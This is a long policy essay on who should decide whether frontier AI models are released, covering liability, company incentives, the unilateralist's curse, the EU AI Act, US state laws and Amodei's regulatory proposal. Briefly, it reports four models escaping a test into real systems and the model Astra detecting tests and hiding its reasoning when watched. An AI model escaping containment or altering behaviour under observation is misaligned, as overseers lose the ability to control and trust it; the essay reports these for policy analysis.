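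There are good objections to Weil's plan. In the example, punitive damages are 50 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional, and most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it would have to decide how likely it was that the same carelessness could have led to something much worse, which experts couldn't agree on. Higher penalties for near misses would also give developers a stronger reason to hide them.

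A company also doesn't receive all the benefits it creates. In the table, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would refuse any risk above 0.04%, although society would gain from accepting risks up to 0.2%. The developer could capture some of the customers' benefit by raising prices, but probably not all of it.

Compulsory insurance has the advantage that insurers would want to inspect a model before covering it. But if Anthropic is right about the insurance industry, a requirement to insure against the full loss would amount to a ban. A lower requirement would leave the worst outcomes uncovered. The United States accepted that compromise for nuclear power. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a joint fund, and the law caps what they owe beyond that.

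### Bias without greed

Better incentives wouldn't remove every bias. People who think a project is dangerous are less likely to work on it, so its staff will tend to be optimistic even if nobody cares about money. Suppose engineers' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and only those who put it below 5% take the job. The average estimate among the staff is then 2.5%, compared with 10% among all the engineers. Asking more employees won't correct this.

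Anthropic is a more complicated case, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and many of its staff joined for its reputation for caution. They may have rated the danger higher than most engineers do, but they also had to believe that building the technology themselves would help. thezvi writes that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify the company's strategy. The belief may still be true, but if Amodei stopped holding it, he would have to give up his job or change the whole company, so outsiders should give his confidence less weight than a neutral expert's.

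The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten laboratories have the same model, and publishing its weights would do more harm than good. All ten are well-meaning and careful, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one laboratory publishes, which is enough to make the weights public. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to 88%.

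The most optimistic laboratory therefore decides for everyone. This happens even without a race, and even if every laboratory is a charity that wishes the others well. The 65% figure assumes that the laboratories' mistakes are independent. But laboratories that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always did, the chance would stay at 10%.

Each laboratory can reduce the problem by demanding stronger evidence than it would if it were deciding alone. Suppose publication has a true value of −1.28 units, and each of ten laboratories estimates that value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory that publishes whenever its estimate is above zero has a 10% chance of publishing by mistake. If all ten publish only when their estimates are above about 1, the chance that at least one publishes falls from 65% to 10%.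 The stricter threshold would rarely prevent a beneficial publication. If publication were worth +1.28 units, each laboratory would still approve it about 60% of the time, so at least one of the ten almost certainly would.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest sharing information, voting or deferring to an institution that can decide for the group. Companies that keep their test results secret can do little of this. But a developer about to publish a model can at least ask why others with similar models haven't published theirs, and treat their restraint as evidence against publishing.

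The unilateralist's curse is strongest for open weights because nobody can reverse another laboratory's decision to publish them. It also works in the other direction when any one person can stop an action. For example, OpenAI's rule that any one of several leaders may veto a training run lets the most pessimistic leader decide. Erring toward caution seems better when a mistaken veto delays training by a few weeks and the effects of a mistaken approval might be permanent.

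### Evidence about motives

The clearest conflict between formal authority and financial interest came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

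Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the chief executive back after the board fired him. They may also have trusted him or feared that the company would collapse. The episode is weak evidence about safety, because a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It does show the limits of the board's power. Directors without shares had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but they couldn't keep him out when the staff and the largest investor opposed them.

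Anthropic's IPO gave many more people a financial interest in its decisions. In its October filing, the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within a year, mostly for computing. That is more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. It has enough cash to survive a delay of months, but a delay of several years would be much harder to afford.

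The warning is evidence of a cost, but it is little help in predicting what executives will do when they face it. Companies list almost every risk they can think of, because investors can sue them over an omission. Even so, Anthropic's list was unusually long. An earlier draft gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, compared with 38 of 277 for SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The draft also described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research. That share may be low because safety research needs less computing power than training does, so the share of staff working on it would be a useful comparison.

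The filing did have one clear benefit, which was to disclose for the first time that four models had got out of a badly configured test and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic might have published this anyway, but the listing made it legally dangerous to withhold.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its filing five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes at the close that day, so the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy them.

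The price had already jumped about 11% in the previous session, before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, a computer-written alert, lists the index purchases and a higher revenue forecast as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news. The shares had fallen from $111.53 on their first day to below $83 within a week, then passed $123 in early December, as Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports. With swings this large, nobody could detect whether investors thought the delay would cost the company 1% of its value.

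The rise counts against the claim that the market severely punishes any delay, but it doesn't show why Amodei ordered one. Each founder became about $3.5 billion richer on paper that day, and Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or fundraising. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launched so many products that year that almost any essay would have appeared near a launch.

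Private lobbying is often better evidence of what a company wants than a public essay. The blog Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, the blog says, a member of Anthropic's policy team said the company would change that language. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have given up something it wanted because of criticism.

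Some decisions seem to go against the financial interests of the people who made them. Anthropic gave up sales when it delayed Mythos, and Amodei described the later hold on new models as costly. Altman signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its own flotation while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He may also have had commercial reasons to wait, but executives who only wanted to get rich quickly would be unlikely to postpone a flotation.

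The July 2026 statement by more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies shows that worry isn't limited to outsiders. Many of the signatories presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their concern is probably sincere. However, they asked for international coordination and not for their own employer to stop alone, which would have cost them more. They also didn't accuse executives of acting from greed. Mills reports a more direct accusation from unnamed researchers and employees, who fear that their executives will choose profits over safety. These fears are predictions from unnamed sources, so they are a reason to investigate the executives' motives but don't establish them.

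People who resign usually give up pay or unvested shares, which is a reason to believe they are as worried as they say. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after joining earlier in the year for its safety reputation. He called its safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI, a little-known website. He was criticizing competition more than anyone's character. When David Robinson left OpenAI, he criticized the industry's culture. Both had seen more than outsiders have, but leaving doesn't prove that their estimate of the danger is right. Resignations also make the selection problem worse, because the most worried people are gone when the company makes its next decision.

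### Checks on personal interest

Anthropic planned from early on to hand control of its board to experts with only a limited financial interest in its success, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. The idea is sound because a trustee without shares gains from a successful release only as other members of the public do. In the simple example, such a trustee would want to stop at a 10% risk instead of 53.5%. But the trustees depend on the company for information, and the founders and employees can together overrule them. Mowshowitz adds that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

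Employees vote on such special matters through a separate class of shares, which Anthropic gives them almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. This cleverly weakens the influence of personal greed, but employees still have a reason to want a higher share price, because they believe it would let their pledged shares do more good.

Founder control also protects the company from impatient investors. Before the IPO, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger product. Investors can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money and hire staff, but they can't vote the founders out. Google's and Amazon's shares carry no votes. Founder control therefore protects the public better from shareholders who want faster releases than from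 founders who are too optimistic.

Changing how executives are paid could remove some of the worst incentives. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of raising the share price from $100 to $120 and a 20% chance of making the shares worthless. On average, shareholders would lose $4 a share, but an executive with options to buy at $100 would gain $16 a share, because the options go unused if the price collapses. Paying the executive in shares that they can't sell for ten years would expose them to the same losses as other shareholders. But neither the executive nor the company would bear the full harm to society, because the shares can't lose more than their whole value however many people die.

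Developers could more easily change the pay of the few people who approve safety decisions. A company could give its head of safety a fixed salary and no shares, and do the same for directors who oversee releases. Anthropic's trustees already have no financial stake, but at least one director does. MarketBeat reports that Christopher Liddell bought about $3.5 million of shares at the flotation price, although its figures for his total holding are inconsistent. The board as a whole therefore isn't a disinterested check on the executives, though owning shares doesn't make a director reckless.

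Whistleblower protection helps when all of these people fail to act. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the law may not protect an engineer who finds a problem while working on a product. Companies have used pay to keep people quiet. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

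Going public has made the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program more useful to Anthropic employees. An employee who knows that the company has misled its shareholders about safety can tell the commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The award could make up for much of what the employee would lose by speaking out, but it is available only if the company has broken securities law. If an executive tells investors the truth about a serious risk and then takes that risk, the employee has nothing to report to the commission.

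## How regulators decide what to allow

A regulator, unlike an AI company's founders and employees, has no shares in the company and is supposed to count the harm to everyone. Whether it can prevent a bad release depends mainly on who has to prove what. There are four basic arrangements, and many dangerous industries operate under several at once.

| Arrangement | Who has to prove what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
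|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer must show an official that the product is safe enough | Nobody may sell it |
| Duty to assess and disclose | The developer must show that it studied the risks and reported them | The developer decides |
| Power to intervene afterwards | An official must show that the product is dangerous enough to restrict | It stays on sale |
| Liability | A victim must show that the product caused harm, and often that the developer was careless | The victim bears the loss |

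The last column is especially important for frontier models, because the evidence about them is often inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. A strict approval system might have kept the model off the market until someone could determine that. Under the other three arrangements, Anthropic could release it.

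Liability does little to prevent the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. For catastrophic risks, the other three arrangements matter more.

### Drug approval and the fear of blame

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug normally tests it on animals, gets permission to test it on people, and runs three phases of human trials. It then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to review an ordinary application in about ten months. If the agency finds the evidence of safety or benefit too weak, the company cannot sell the drug.

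In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She withheld approval and kept asking for better data, and in the meantime doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. President Kennedy gave her a medal for her decision in 1962.

If Frances Kelsey of the FDA had approved thalidomide, people would have blamed her for the resulting birth defects. But if an official delays a useful drug by a year, families usually never learn that it could have saved a relative who died. Officials therefore have a personal reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires.

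The earlier release example, with a gain of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, illustrates how large this bias might be. Society breaks even at a risk of about 9%. An official who expects blame for the whole loss, but for only a tenth of the forgone gain, breaks even at 10/1,010, or about 1%. That official would refuse every model with a risk between 1% and 9%, even though releasing such models would benefit society on average.

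Patients can press regulators to approve drugs faster, as AIDS activists did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. The agency later sped up its approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The activists could organise because they knew that they were ill and which drugs they wanted. The people whose diseases an unreleased AI model would help to cure can't organise, because nobody knows who they are. However, the developer, its investors and its customers would complain loudly about a delay, and they have far more money than AIDS patients had. The fear of blame may therefore affect AI regulators less than it affects the FDA.

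Review time also matters more for AI than for drugs. A good drug stays useful for decades, so a ten-month review takes up little of that time. Leading American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same review would outlast almost any model's lead. An approval system for AI would have to be much faster, or cover only the few models that might be dangerous.

### Dependence on the industry

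Regulators can also become too lenient. Economists call it capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery if officials hope for jobs in the industry, hear mostly from its lobbyists, or rely on its engineers for the facts. In the release example, an official who gives full weight to the forgone gain but only a tenth to the harm would accept any risk up to 50%.

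The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. It certified the aircraft with a flight-control system that could act on a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA is also a model for AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls a framework that Anthropic published in June a proposal for FAA-style testing.

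AI regulators would probably depend on companies even more than aviation regulators do, because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best and own the computers that run them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

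An agency influenced by both regulatory capture and the fear of blame could be lenient with the large companies it knows well and slow with newcomers, which would be worse than either bias alone.

### Who can stop a release today

| Law or arrangement | Who can stop a release | On what grounds | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | Not publicly, as of early December 2026 |
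| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No regulator | None | No |
| White House accord | Only the companies themselves | Their own judgement | No known case |
| US export controls | The federal government | National security or foreign policy | Yes, for two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| British testing agreements | Only the companies themselves | Their own judgement | No known case |
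| China's rules for public AI services | The authorities | The service hasn't passed a required assessment | Companies need clearance before they launch |

### A developer's path through European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and disclose risks, and gives regulators the power to intervene. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

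METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows what a developer's procedure might look like. In the template, the developer starts identifying risks when pretraining begins. It always considers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and adds other risks if the model's abilities suggest them.

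For each risk, the company describes tiers of severity, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities. One of METR's sample tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking exercises that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company would need strong protection against theft of the model's weights before developing it. To release it, the company would also have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

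The company then runs quick tests whenever effective computing power doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. It carries out a full assessment before the model goes on sale. The company compares the results with its risk tiers, leaves a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and reassesses the risk. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

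Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, the developer sets the standard for release and decides whether it has met it. The AI Office can question the decision but doesn't have to approve it. To make the internal decision more careful, the code requires companies to assign four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Dividing responsibility this way helps if the person who checks the assessment isn't the person who wants the release, but both may work for the same company and own its shares.

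Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask for extra safeguards under the Act if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where necessary and appropriate. It would need more than a suspicion, but it wouldn't have to prove that a disaster was likely.

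So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, received questions about safety. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

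On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the process is slow compared with the industry, and a developer may already be selling a new model by the time officials understand the previous one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two weeks after the first letters, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October.

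Virkkunen suggested a simpler test. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her saying that warnings of extreme danger might be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A rule like this would punish honesty, because a developer that reported a danger would lose the European market, while one that had never looked for it could keep selling.

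The Commission's power to stop a release covers only the European market, so it probably couldn't stop an American company from using a model for its own research in California. A recall also couldn't retrieve copies of open weights. European businesses would lose any withdrawn model they relied on, which gives officials a reason to hesitate until Europe has models of its own. Virkkunen wants Europe to build them so that it doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones.

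### Disclosure laws in the United States

Two American state legislatures have passed bans on releasing dangerous AI models, but neither ban became law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such prohibition. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025, but the final text omits it.

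The remaining rules mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models and to tell the authorities about serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, compared with California's usual 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. For a company of that size, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is much larger, equal to about 11 days' revenue.

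Publishing risk reports can still embarrass a company into acting. thezvi finds that developers' reports often reveal things that embarrass them or alarm everyone else, although an unwilling company could probably game them. Illinois has added outside audits, which should make false claims riskier. An auditor can find that a company skipped a promised test, but the finding prevents a release only if someone has the power and the will to act on it.

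The White House accord of September 2026 goes further than the state laws in some ways but is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing out would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His argument holds for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one model with weak safeguards.

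On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government used export controls to force Anthropic to halt access to two of its frontier models. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The most forceful known American intervention used a law designed to keep technology away from foreign opponents. It shows that officials can quickly withdraw a model from customers when they have the legal power. But export controls don't require proof that a model is unsafe, and they give outsiders little chance to question a decision. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The ban doesn't show that the June decision was political, but a public process with a stated safety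 standard would make it easier to settle suspicions that it was.

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, and senators from both parties have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) says the prospects for a law may improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

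### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has considerable expertise and tests many of these models before release, but companies give it access by agreement and can release a model whatever it finds. American export-control authorities can block exports but have relatively little expertise.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice this covers most chatbots. The authorities pay a lot of attention to political content, so the checks are not mainly meant to prevent pandemics or loss of control. The rules exempt research and internal use that doesn't offer a service to the public.

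### Amodei's proposal

Amodei has asked for binding rules several times in 2026. In June, he wrote that governments should test frontier models as they test cars, aircraft and drugs, and that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, he proposed five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
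- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block the training or use of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

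The government could also use a defined administrative process to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and existing liability law would stay in force.

This is broader than the draft bill Anthropic had offered legislators in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, from one of three listed causes. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

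The word "imminent" would have made a large difference. Suppose evaluators found that a model had a 1% yearly chance of helping to cause a pandemic with a million deaths. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but the developer's lawyers could argue that a 1% chance isn't imminent. Under Amodei's November principles, officials could call the risk unacceptable. On the other hand, a judge would make it harder for the government to suspend a model for political reasons.

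The waiting period is meant to keep people in charge as models contribute more to designing their successors. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rule would be easier to enforce than a general requirement to proceed carefully, because an inspector could check when a company finished a model and when it began using that model for research.

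The required wait applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and someone has to decide what counts as significant. If the law set the limit at a 10% improvement, a developer could make ten improvements of 5% each and end up with a model 63% better without ever triggering the wait. Lifland projects a two-month delay to the full automation of AI research, on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement.

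### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could help regulators rely less on what companies tell them. An outside tester normally receives a finished model and a document describing its safeguards. An embedded evaluator could also read internal messages, talk to engineers, and check whether the monitoring the document describes is switched on.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Amodei made giving outsiders access to non-public information the first step of his September plan. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows both the value and the limits of such access. Outsiders could not have done the work from public information, and the question was urgent because Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster AI progress, as Hyperdimensional's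 *Iron Makes Iron* reports. But Anthropic removed so much evidence from the public version that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reasonably complain that the result lacked rigour. They also suggested that greater spending on computing power might explain the improvement.

A law could deal with this by letting evaluators give the full evidence to a regulator, even if the public received a shorter version. It would also need to protect the evaluators' independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, but normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one. The October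 draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but that isn't enough to protect evaluators' independence if the developer can hire someone else the next year.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that only companies able to pay large legal teams could comply with rules like Amodei's. He argues that these companies would help write the rules and then shut others out. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly asks who would benefit most.

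Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million. However, Amodei's proposal is for frontier models, and a company that can afford to train one can probably afford a few lawyers and testers. If the waiting period covered only models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own version, it would also burden the leader more than its followers.

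The concern about who writes the rules is more serious. A large developer could support a requirement it already meets and oppose one that would slow it down. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies and asking people who own no shares in the industry to draft the technical standards, but the second step is difficult because there are too few independent experts.

### Could officials use the power well?

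Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. The June suspension is a reason to take this complaint seriously, because it showed how much power officials can already have without a public safety standard. Amodei's defined process would limit that power better than export controls do.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model might do, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies could then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval" from regulators.

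This is a strong argument against trusting a passing test result, and it fits the weaknesses of safety cases. It is less convincing as an argument against letting officials block models at all, because a test that can't prove a model is safe can still show that it is dangerous. Lifland, who works for the same group, expects officials' decisions to be contested and sees many problems with giving them the power to block models. He supports it anyway because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks for the public.

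The group prefers to limit how much computing power a company can use for AI research. Inspectors could measure that without predicting a model's behaviour. But a cap on all AI research would also slow useful work unless it exempted safety research, and officials would then have to judge which research counts as safety research.

### Does the proposal do enough?

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that Amodei's plan would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

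Yoon is right that a 60-to-90-day wait is no guarantee. If researchers still don't understand a model after 90 days, the company could go ahead unless an agency extended the wait or used its power to block. The proposal's strength depends much more on what officials would do with that power than on the length of the wait.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the only federal bill it had supported was the much weaker October draft. He was milder about that draft when it appeared, calling it "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Even so, he proposes a good test, in which someone writes a strong bill based on the essay and Anthropic says publicly whether it would support the bill.

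A federal law could leave people less protected if it replaced state laws before the new system worked. The Institute for Security and Technology found this risk in OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, which described how state law would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess the models. Anthropic's October draft carried a similar risk, although Anthropic (2026) had written in its June framework that states should keep full authority without a strong federal law.

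### The case for leaving the decision to companies

Many people want governments to interfere very little with AI developers, though few defend complete freedom for them. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces" and argues that strict rules could help China catch up. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, speaking for himself, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but fears policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI" and ignore the effects on growth and national security.

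Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, write that "slowing down AI progress should not be taken lightly" because that progress could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still recommend that governments make preparations that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be exaggerated, so that officials could slow development later if they had to.

Laws can also go out of date faster than company policies. A January article in Lawfare warned that definitions in current bills might not fit future models. This is a good reason to let an agency update technical thresholds, but a weaker reason to let the company decide.

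In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes the present arrangement as letting companies race ahead and "trusting them to hit the brakes if things get dangerous". She credits OpenAI with pausing its largest training run, but says it later released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half of its tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

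Rodriguez argues for a slowdown, and uncertainty isn't proof that the release was wrong. OpenAI had added safeguards and restricted the model's most dangerous cyber abilities. But under an approval system, OpenAI would have had to persuade someone else that these measures were enough.
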